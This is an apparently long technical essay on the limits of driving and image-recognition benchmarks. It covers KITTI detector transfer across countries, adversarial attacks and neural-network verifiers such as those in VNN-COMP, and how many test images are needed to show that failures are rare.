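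The minimum height acts as a limit on distance. In the supplement to a later study, Wang and colleagues calculate that a car of average height is 40 pixels tall at 27 metres. By the same formula, it is 25 pixels tall at about 43 metres, and KITTI leaves out cars beyond that distance. Assuming one second to react and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 83 metres from 100 km/h. A perfect score would therefore not show that a system can detect a stationary car on the motorway in time.

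### Rule changes and current leaders

KITTI's scoring rules have changed several times, so scores from different years are not always comparable. Until April 2017, a bug in the scoring program counted some detections of small objects as false alarms. Until October 2019, KITTI averaged precision over 11 levels of recall, one of which was zero, so a detector whose most confident box was correct got at least one eleventh of the full score, or 9.1%, even if it found nothing else.

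KITTI withholds its test labels, limits each team to three submissions a month, and rejects minor variations on existing methods. These rules limit tuning on the test set, but the car leaderboard still had about 450 entries in March 2026.

The leading entries then scored 98.06% for cars, 86.37% for cyclists and 80.13% for pedestrians on boxes in the camera image at the moderate difficulty level. Nine entries for cars were within one point of each other. Pedestrians had the lowest top score, although a pedestrian's box needs less overlap than a car's to count as correct, and the method that achieved it, F-PointNet, dates from 2017. Teams seem to have put more effort into cars, which have a much longer list of entries, whereas a safety engineer would probably have given pedestrians priority.

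### From Karlsruhe to America

KITTI's test images come from the same car and the same area as its training images. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues measured how well detectors work elsewhere. They converted four newer datasets to KITTI's format, trained two lidar-only detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of the five datasets, and tested every trained detector on all five.

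The same pixel height corresponds to different distances on different cameras, so Wang and colleagues defined the levels by distance instead. Their moderate level covers cars up to 70 metres away. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP at that level, on images kept out of training.

| Test data | Recorded in | Rain / night | Average car: length × width × height (m) | Trained on KITTI | Trained on the same dataset |
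|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | No / no | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | No / yes | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 | 22.3 | 44.2 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | Yes / yes | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 | 8.3 | 21.2 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | No / no | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 | 33.7 | 65.5 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | Yes / yes | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 | 12.3 | 67.9 |

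(The running text of the paper gives 11.9 and 85.3 as the moderate scores on Waymo's data. Its own table lists these under easy.)

The detector trained on KITTI scores 12.3 on Waymo's data, while the same design trained on Waymo's data scores 67.9. The design can therefore do the task, and the low score comes from the training data. PIXOR shows the same pattern, with a bird's-eye AP on Waymo's data of 23.4 after training on KITTI and 76.4 after training on Waymo.

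Rain and darkness can't be the main reason for the drop. Lyft, like KITTI, recorded only by day and in clear weather, and the score there still falls by half. More varied training data doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Waymo's data includes rain, night and three cities, but a PointRCNN trained on it scores only 13.2 on clear days in Karlsruhe.

Even when PointRCNN is trained and tested on KITTI, its score falls from 84.9 for cars within 30 metres to 51.4 between 30 and 50 metres and 12.0 between 50 and 70 metres. Wang and colleagues suspect that KITTI has too few labelled cars at that range to learn from. Some of their scores for distant cars in nuScenes are exactly 9.1, the score for a single confident correct detection under the old 11-level rule, so the detector probably found almost none of those cars.

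### A car found but scored as missed

A car counts as missed if the detector overlooks it, or if the detector finds it but draws a poor box around it. The fall from 67.9 to 12.3 in America therefore doesn't by itself show that the detector overlooked most of the cars.

Suppose the true car is 5.0 metres long, 1.9 metres wide and 1.8 metres high. A detector used to smaller cars draws a box of 4.0 × 1.65 × 1.5 metres, perfectly centred on it. The predicted box lies entirely inside the true one, so the overlap is simply the ratio of their volumes:

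$$\text{IoU}=\frac{4.0\times1.65\times1.5}{5.0\times1.9\times1.8}=\frac{9.9}{17.1}\approx0.58.$$

This is below 0.7, so under KITTI's rules the detection counts as both a missed car and a false alarm. Using the averages in the table, a box the size of KITTI's average car placed inside Waymo's average car has an even lower IoU, 0.53. A detector whose only error was using KITTI's car size would fail on the average car in all four newer datasets.

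Two experiments suggest that the detectors mostly found the cars but got their sizes wrong. In the first, Wang and colleagues tested detectors trained on each of the five datasets on KITTI and gradually lowered the overlap required between a predicted box and the true one. Below 0.4, the detectors trained on the other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they had found the cars. In the second, they took every predicted box that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and gave it the car's true size, without changing its position or direction. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo's data rose from 12.3 to 63.0.

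AP can therefore fall without a matching fall in safety, since a car can still brake for a slightly undersized box. How much the error matters depends on where the missing part lies and what the car is doing. In the example, the centred box ends half a metre short of the real bumper at each end, which could cause a collision when parking but makes little difference to emergency braking from 40 metres away. If the detector had placed the rear of the box correctly and left the whole missing metre at the front, a car behind would have had the right distance. The IoU is 0.58 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a score that weights errors by danger.

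The experiments do not show that the detectors were safe, either. A box of the right size can be 1.7 metres too near or too far and still reach an overlap of 0.4. Giving the boxes their true size also raises the score of a detector trained on Waymo's data to 74.4, still 11 points above the KITTI detector. Wang and colleagues tested only cars, so they do not report how well the detectors find pedestrians in another country. They found that pedestrians differ less in size between datasets and expect a size correction to help less with them.

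The choice of score affects rankings too. Ma (2023), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection*, notes that camera-based methods at the top of KITTI's leaderboard struggle to do well on nuScenes. Swapping the two benchmarks' scoring rules showed that the rules were the main cause. nuScenes accepts a box if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground, and it measures size errors separately, so the undersized box in the example would count as a hit.

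### Correcting for car size

If car size is the main problem, correcting for the local average should fix much of it. Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest adds the average difference in size to every box the detector draws. The second resizes each labelled car in the lidar training scans, along with its box, so that the average size matches the new place, and then trains the detector a little further on these scans. The third trains the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place.

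| Trained on → tested on | Unchanged | Size added to boxes | Resized training cars | Ten new scenes | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 22.3 | 7.9 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.3 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 55.3 | 67.9 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 13.2 | 3.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 | 68.9 |

Adding the size difference to the boxes mostly makes the results worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly to the cars it sees, so adding the full difference overshoots. Training on resized cars closes about two thirds of the gap on Waymo's data without any new labels. Using ten labelled scenes works slightly better there, which is encouraging for a company that wants to enter a new market, because labelling ten scenes is cheap.

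Wang and colleagues also tried averages from sales figures instead of a driving dataset. In those figures, the average new car was 5.15 metres long in the United States and 4.40 metres in Germany. Correcting with these averages worked slightly less well, but still much better than no correction.

The sales figures also raise doubts about whether the cars themselves explain the difference. New cars in the two countries differ by only 14 cm in width, while the labelled cars in KITTI are on average 37 cm narrower than those in the other datasets. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation because most boxes fit tightly around the lidar points. But annotators may also have drawn their boxes by different rules or counted different vehicles as cars. Waymo labels every kind of vehicle as a car, so a detector that correctly recognised a bus would lose points on its data. A Ford pickup is a car in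 Argoverse but sometimes a truck in nuScenes.

These differences are easy to detect. A network trained to tell which dataset a car's lidar points came from was right about 99% of the time, whereas accuracy in a similar test on the old and new CIFAR-10 images was 53.1%. The car's dimensions alone identified the dataset much less reliably than the pattern of points did, but they explained most of the lost AP, so a test that detects a shift does not measure the harm the shift does.

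Detectors also lose accuracy between American datasets, so differences between Germany and the US can't explain all of the loss. A PointRCNN trained on Lyft's data from Palo Alto scores 53.2 on Waymo's, almost 15 points below one trained on Waymo's own data, although Waymo recorded partly in the next town. Correcting for car size helped less here and sometimes reduced accuracy. Different lidars probably explain part of the remaining loss. A car in Waymo's data has about ten times as many lidar points on it as one in nuScenes.

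### Wrong labels and imperfect references

KITTI's labels have needed corrections from the start. In July 2012, its maintainers used corrections from online crowd workers to update the bounding boxes and the labels showing which objects were partly hidden. The next day, they marked regions containing unlabelled objects so that detectors would no longer lose points for finding real pedestrians there. Later log entries record improved distance maps and errors in the reference labels for roads.

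People do not recognise the object in about 2% of KITTI's hard-level boxes. The annotators had lidar points to guide them, which may be why they could mark objects that are barely visible in the picture. According to KITTI, this limits recall at the hard level to 98%, and the scores for that level are published only for reference.

The log lists only the mistakes somebody noticed, so it can't provide an error rate like the ones Northcutt and colleagues estimated for MNIST and CIFAR.

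KITTI's reference answers for stereo are not fully independent of the methods being evaluated. To align the lidar with the cameras, Geiger and colleagues matched a few points by hand and minimised disagreement with the best stereo methods in the benchmark. This probably made little difference, but any error those methods shared could have affected the reference answers.

### Artificial weather

KITTI has no rain, snow or fog, so researchers have added simulated versions, much as CIFAR-10-C does for small photographs. Yinpeng Dong, Caixin Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, applied 27 kinds of disturbance to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's data, including bad weather, faulty sensors and errors caused by motion. Simulated snow has to change the lidar data as well as the picture, because flakes reflect some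 laser pulses and create points where there is no object.

Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and detectors that combined cameras with lidar were more robust. Errors caused by motion, such as incorrect compensation for the car's own movement during a lidar scan, did the most damage to all the detectors, so testing only for snow and fog would have missed the most harmful corruptions.

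Artificial snow changes only the sensor data. Real snow also covers lane markings, and pedestrians wear hoods and walk in the road where it blocks the pavement. Capturing those changes requires new recordings.

### What newer datasets add

The Waymo and nuScenes datasets fill some of KITTI's most obvious gaps. Both include rain and night scenes, so a developer can measure how much worse a detector gets after dark, which is impossible with KITTI. Both also include views from cameras facing in several directions, so they can show a cyclist approaching from the side. Waymo's dataset has more than 190,000 frames, compared with KITTI's 15,000.

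KITTI-360, a successor to KITTI from a group that includes Geiger, covers more than 70 kilometres of road and has much more detailed labels, which allow finer tests of street-scene perception. But the recordings come from the suburbs of Karlsruhe, so a good result is little evidence of how well a system would perform in Phoenix.

In 2025, Nvidia published about 1,700 hours of driving from 25 countries, enough to train a detector on some countries and test it on others. This would show how much worse the detector performs in a new country, separately from the effect of a different company's sensors and labelling rules.

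Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, in which one model plans a path from camera images, contains about 4,000 short recordings of rare situations. Human raters judged possible paths, and a model scores well if its path is close to one they preferred. This is closer to measuring safety than box overlap is, because an undersized box doesn't lower the score if the planned path is still good. But as with KITTI, nothing in the recording reacts to what the model does.

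## Attacks and proofs for small pixel changes

New recordings from another city add images to a test, but each image still tests only one input. Researchers who study small pixel changes start from one image and ask whether any slightly altered version would change the classifier's answer. They can search for such a version with an attack, or try to prove that none exists.

Both approaches use the idea of local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image if its answer stays the same for every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most a small amount, *ε* (epsilon). With $f_j(x)$ for the score that the network gives class *j* on image *x*, the answer is the class with the highest score, and local robustness at *x* means that

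$$\arg\max_j f_j(x')=\arg\max_j f_j(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon.$$

Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An *ε* of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue in each of its 1,024 pixels. If each value can move up to eight steps either way, it has 17 possible settings, which gives $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$, too many to test one by one.

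A classifier can be locally robust at an image it labels incorrectly. For example, if it labels an image of a stop sign and every nearby image as a deer warning, it is locally robust at the original image. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test images at which the classifier is both correct and locally robust.

They rarely know this figure exactly. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at an image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed the alteration that works. Accuracy under attack can therefore be too high but not too low. A proof settles the matter for one image, but the program that looks for proofs may run out of time on an image where the classifier is in fact robust. Certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct answer and a proof, can therefore be too low but not too high:

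$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

### Attack scores on CIFAR-10

A typical attack uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score of the correct class. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score. If a pixel has moved more than *ε* from its original value, the attack brings it back to that limit. It repeats these steps many times, often from several random starting points.

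A team that tests its network with a weak attack gets a robustness score that is too high. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, makes the scores of different teams comparable. Some of its attacks use the network's internals, and others use only its outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to standardise its evaluations.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had an accuracy of 93.68% on unmodified images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. It therefore misclassified about 630 of the 10,000 test images without an attack and at least 2,629 with one. On CIFAR-100, the leading entry's accuracy fell from 75.22% to 42.66% under attack.

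The leaderboard scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower any of them. MeanSparse, the runner-up on CIFAR-10, adds an extra operation to an existing robust network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced this to 73.10%. The network was the same in both tests, so its robust accuracy was never above 73.10%.

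The scores also depend heavily on *ε*. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives results for a much smaller network design with one standard training method. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A program that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10% under any attack.

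The right target may not be 100% either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leading entry's design, also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled its network. Some of these images confused people too, because they no longer looked like their original class. The original label no longer fits such an image, so a network that changes its answer may be right. The definition of local robustness assumes that a change of at most *ε* never changes what an image shows, but this is not always true for 32 × 32 pixel images with *ε* = 8/255.

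Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design. Every robust network was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the directly matched pairs. For a system that is rarely attacked, this loss could outweigh the added robustness, especially as robust training brought no extra benefit on Recht and colleagues' new images.

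### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs at once. The simplest kind passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and calculates

$$h=\max(0,\ x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h-0.1.$$

Most of the networks in this section use the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The difference $x_1-x_2$ ranges from $0.4-0.3=0.1$ to $0.6-0.1=0.5$. ReLU leaves these values unchanged because they are positive, so *h* lies in [0.1, 0.5] and *y* in [0.1, 0.9]. The verifier has used a few additions and multiplications to prove that *y* is positive for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

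For an image classifier, each input ranges over an interval extending *ε* on either side of a pixel's original value, and *y* is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. The classifier is robust at an image if *y* stays positive throughout these intervals for every other class. This takes nine comparisons for CIFAR-10 and 42 for GTSRB.

Interval bounds are always valid, but they are often too wide to prove anything. Consider a second network with one input *x* between 0.4 and 0.6:

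$$h_1=\max(0,\ x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x-0.5),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-0.35.$$

The intervals are [0.4, 0.6] for $h_1$ and [0, 0.1] for $h_2$. The lower bound for *y* is therefore $0.4-0.1-0.35=-0.05$, and the proof fails even though *y* never falls below 0.05. The calculation combined the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which would require *x* to be 0.4 and 0.6 at the same time. In a network with many layers, these errors accumulate until the output interval is too wide to be useful.

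One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.5, then $h_2$ is zero and *y* is at least $0.4-0.35=0.05$. If *x* lies between 0.5 and 0.6, then $h_1$ is at least 0.5, $h_2$ is at most 0.1, and *y* is again at least 0.05. The two cases cover every allowed input, so *y* is always positive. Branch-and-bound automates this by calculating bounds, splitting any case it can't yet decide, and repeating until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

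Another remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line that still depends on the input. In the example, $h_2$ never exceeds $0.5(x-0.4)$ on the allowed range, and $h_1$ equals *x*. Therefore

$$y\ \ge\ x-0.5(x-0.4)-0.35\ =\ 0.5x-0.15\ \ge\ 0.05,$$

which proves the result without any splitting. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound and run both on graphics processors.

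Splitting takes a lot of computation because each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of combinations. With 20 such neurons there are up to about a million combinations, and with 100 there are up to about $10^{30}$. A verifier can usually rule out most of these without examining them. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, point out that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that exact answers are possible for ReLU networks, but that tools often compute approximate bounds instead to save time.

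### How much robustness a verifier can certify

Certified training makes networks easier to verify. The developer calculates bounds during training and penalises the network when they are too loose to guarantee the right answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for four CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones.

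| Network | *ε* | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6–35.9% |

At 2/255, the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it could still be more robust, because the verifier left 1,433 of that network's images undecided. Processing those images one after another would have taken more than 16 days. A developer who chose between the two networks by certified accuracy might pick the one that is easier to verify rather than the more robust one.

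At *ε* = 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, less than half the RobustBench leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure how loose either bound is. A developer who wants proofs gives up accuracy even on unaltered images, of which the certified network misclassifies 43% and the leader about 6%. However, the only evidence for the leader's robustness is the failure of known attacks.

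### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it can't decide, and loses 150 for a wrong result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools for 2025, and thirteen took part in 2026.

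The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, including all 1,080 queries about small text classifiers. The table gives its results on the sets that use MNIST, CIFAR or GTSRB most directly. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Images | Networks | Parameters | Queries | Seconds per query | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
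|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 9 fully connected | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 30 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 6 with certified training | – | 60 | 360 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| GTSRB | 3 binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

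(The 30 and 360 seconds are averages calculated from the total time for each set.)

The competition counts a query as solved whether the tool proves the property or refutes it. The winner solved 84% of the queries in the first row but proved robustness in only 14%. A high share of solved queries therefore reflects well on the verifier, but many of those results may show that the networks are not robust.

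The shares are not estimates of robust accuracy either, because whoever proposes a set chooses its queries by difficulty. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a simple method could verify and kept a small proportion with known counterexamples. For the vision transformers, they removed the easy images and those that had been successfully attacked.

Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer set may not reveal false proofs. Attacks had found no counterexample for any of its 200 queries, so a faulty tool that answered "proved" every time would get a perfect score. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner reported proofs for 123. ACT had ten wrong results on other sets, so its perfect score needs an independent check.

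The GTSRB result is the worst. The networks are binarised, which means most of their internal numbers are either +1 or −1, so they can run on cheap hardware with little electricity. The proposers picked three test images for each network and five values of *ε* (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps). No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 queries, and the winning tool found counterexamples in 36. A counterexample for a small *ε* also works for every larger *ε*, so the nine undecided queries probably mostly have small values of *ε*.

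Part of the difficulty comes from binarisation. A binarised neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its input crosses zero, so if the input interval spans zero, the output interval covers the whole range. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary GTSRB classifiers, but it means the competition offers no proof of robustness for any GTSRB sign.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 queries about a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. Another set of queries, Relusplitter, uses older networks, including some for MNIST and CIFAR-10, that have been rewritten to be harder to verify while calculating exactly the same outputs. Two tools solved all 120 queries in this set, while others solved fewer than half. A developer may therefore get a proof for one version of a network but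 not for another that behaves identically.

The competition does not include KITTI. The most similar set uses a small version of the YOLO object detector on 52 × 52 pixel pictures. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved 66 of the 72 queries, but such a proof does not rule out false alarms elsewhere in the picture.

Verifiers also contain bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong results, and even the winner gave one, on a set designed to expose such errors. Some wrong results were invalid counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network. False proofs are harder to catch, because exposing one requires finding a counterexample the tool missed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

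Many verifiers also analyze networks as if they used exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run them. An input very close to the boundary between two answers can therefore get a different answer on another machine.

### What a proof covers

Suppose a verifier proves that the first CIFAR-10 network in the table above is robust at 2/255 for one picture of a truck. If the verifier is correct, no change of up to two brightness steps per value will change the network's answer for this picture, a guarantee that no number of tests could provide.

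The proof applies only to that network and that picture. If the developer trains the network further or compresses it to fit a cheaper chip, its internal numbers change and the verifier must be run again. Another photograph of the same truck, taken from a metre to the left, almost certainly differs by more than two steps in many pixels, so the proof does not cover it. Running the verifier on all 10,000 test images gives the share it can certify, such as 66.04%, but for new images that share is an estimate from a sample, like ordinary accuracy.

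The proof also covers only one kind of change. Real or simulated fog alters many pixels by far more than two steps. So do the stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop signs, although they cover only part of the image. Even shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which no person would notice, can turn a black pixel beside a white edge white, a change of 255 steps.

The proof also does not cover new sign designs. The researchers who proposed the GTSRB set tested two of their networks on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes shared with Germany. The network that did better on German signs had an error rate of 3.6% on those signs, 11.8% on the Belgian signs and 18.5% on the Chinese ones. The other network did slightly worse on German signs but better on Chinese ones. Nobody had tampered with these signs, and a proof of robustness for every German test image would not have ruled out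 the errors.

The value of *ε* also matters, because researchers sometimes choose it to suit the network. Bassan and colleagues, who use verifiers to find which pixels determine an answer, set *ε* to 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB but only 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because that network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness change an ordinary image file can store. A proof of robustness at that *ε* would therefore cover no other picture a camera could save in that format, though it can still be useful for comparing methods.

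A proof can support a modest safety claim if the engineer has a separate reason for choosing the value of *ε*. If measurements show that a camera's electronic noise never changes a pixel by more than two steps, a proof at 2/255 shows that this noise cannot change the network's answer on the certified images. The claim depends on the noise measurements and on how well those images represent the road.

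### Rotation, shear and camera movement

Researchers in verification reply that the method is not limited to independent pixel changes. The input range can describe any change that they can express mathematically. To make a whole picture brighter or darker, for example, one can add the same number *b* to every pixel:

$$x'_i=x_i+b\quad\text{for every pixel } i,\qquad |b|\le 0.2.$$

This allows a change of 51 brightness steps, much larger than the *ε* values above, but the verifier has only one unknown number to handle instead of 3,072. It can split the range of *b* into many short intervals and check each one. Rotation by an unknown angle also has one unknown, although the formula for each pixel is more complicated.

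VNN-COMP includes several sets of this kind. In one, a generative network slants MNIST digits and a classifier then labels them. The verifier treats both as one network and checks a range of slants. The winning tool decided all 72 queries and proved 64 of them. These proofs cover changes that a person can see, which is an advance on proofs that cover a few brightness steps. But they apply only to images the generator can produce, and experiments are needed to check whether those match real slanted handwriting.

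MetaRoom, a dataset for indoor robots, covers camera movement. The winner proved 93 of MetaRoom's 100 queries and refuted six. But the movements are tiny, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre forwards. A robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in ten microseconds, so a proof for one second of movement would require joining 100,000 such ranges.

Another set is closer to the braking problem. A generator creates a camera image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winner proved 8 of the 21 queries and refuted 12, meaning that an input within the permitted range produces an estimate outside the allowed limits. These counterexamples are useful to a developer, but the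 generated images are at most 64 × 64 pixels and may leave out whatever makes real distances hard to judge.

### ACAS Xu and complete specifications

Verification has advanced furthest with small networks whose inputs are a few meaningful quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds. It has five outputs, one for each possible instruction.

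Engineers can state the required properties of such a network directly. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network must not rate "no turn needed" too poorly. This property covers every distance, angle and speed that fits the description, not just small changes to recorded encounters. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which gives 186 queries.

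When researchers first tried to verify these properties, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries, each within 116 seconds, proving 139 and refuting 47. Each refutation gives a specific situation in which a network violates its requirement, so a developer knows what to repair.

Other sets extend this to controllers that must keep a system within safe limits. In one, two to six quantities describe each state, and the property must hold for every state in the range the designers consider. Three tools decided all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

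Image classifiers lack such specifications. An engineer can write down "more than ten kilometres away" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show a pedestrian. Such a description would solve the recognition problem. Verifiers therefore start from labelled pictures and check a small region around each one. Faster computers would let them check more pictures and larger regions, but would not supply a definition of a pedestrian.

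The proofs for ACAS Xu also assume that the five inputs are correct. If a sensor reports the other aircraft as 500 metres further away than it is, the network may give the advice that its proof guarantees, but for the wrong situation.

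## How many test images it takes to show that failures are rare

A proof covers a small region around one picture. To learn how often a system fails on everything else, an engineer has to count failures, which gets harder as the system improves. A classifier good enough for the road may pass a whole test without an error. The confidence interval used earlier for MNIST then shrinks to 0% ± 0, wrongly suggesting that the classifier never fails.

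A better method asks which failure rates would make a clean result implausible. Suppose the classifier fails on a share *p* of all inputs and the test uses *n* independent ones. The probability of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, the engineer rules out every *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest *p* that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

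By the rule of three, if a system makes no failures on n test images, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rate is therefore below 1% after 300 images without a failure, and below 0.1% after 3,000. One failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two raise it to about 6.3, so the test needs proportionally more images to show the same limit.

### 12,630 images or 421 signs

GTSRB's test set has 12,630 images, but they show only about 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. If every image were an independent trial, a perfect score would limit the error rate to 3/12,630, or 0.024%. But if a classifier that classifies one image of a sign correctly always gets the other 29 right too, the test contains only 421 independent trials, and the limit is 3/421, or 0.7%, which is 30 times as high.

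The truth lies somewhere between these figures. Let *r* be the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With *m* images per sign and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for the error on one image, the number of errors on one sign has the variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)r\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)r].$$

For independent images it would be $m\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the number of independent images needed to estimate the error rate with the same precision.

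| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Limit on error rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12,630 | 0.024% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3,238 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 815 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 30 | 421 | 0.7% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by about three quarters. The limits in the two middle rows are approximate because the design effect is a correction for variance, while the rule of three is derived from the probability of seeing no errors.

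An engineer can't estimate *r* from a perfect score, because there are no errors to compare. Stallkamp and colleagues kept several images of each sign because its appearance can change considerably as the car approaches, from low resolution at a distance to motion blur close up. This suggests a correlation below 1. But the winning committee made at least ten of its 68 errors on one overexposed sign. The average was 0.16 errors per sign, so ten on one sign would have been practically impossible if the errors had been independent. An engineer who has no better estimate of *r* should therefore count signs rather than images.

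Even 421 may be too high, because the signs come from one camera and about ten hours of driving. The limit for a single class can also be much worse than the overall one. A class with two signs in the test set could have a true failure rate of 78% and still produce no failures 5% of the time.

If a safety target allows one misread sign in a million, showing that a classifier meets it takes about 3 million encounters (drives past a sign) without a failure. That is about 7,100 times as many encounters as GTSRB's test set contains. Stallkamp and colleagues found 2,416 signs in about ten hours, so recording 3 million at that rate would take about 17 months of driving day and night. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate, because if one sign in 100,000 had a wrong label, a perfect classifier would appear to fail 30 times.

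### From an image to an hour of driving

A test set gives errors per image, while a safety target usually limits failures per hour or per mile. The simplest conversion assumes that one wrong answer is enough to cause a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use it for flight control. With a failure probability *p* per input and *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

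$$P=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

If an aircraft's software processes ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 on a ten-hour flight. For the probability of failure on that flight to be at most one in a billion, the error rate per input, *p*, must be no higher than $2.8\times10^{-15}$.

A sign reader can tolerate far more errors per image if it combines several images, as Pai's did. With a majority vote over 30 images, an error rate of 1% per image and independent errors, the chance of misreading a sign is

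$$\sum_{i=16}^{30}\binom{30}{i}0.01^i\,0.99^{30-i}\approx 10^{-24}.$$

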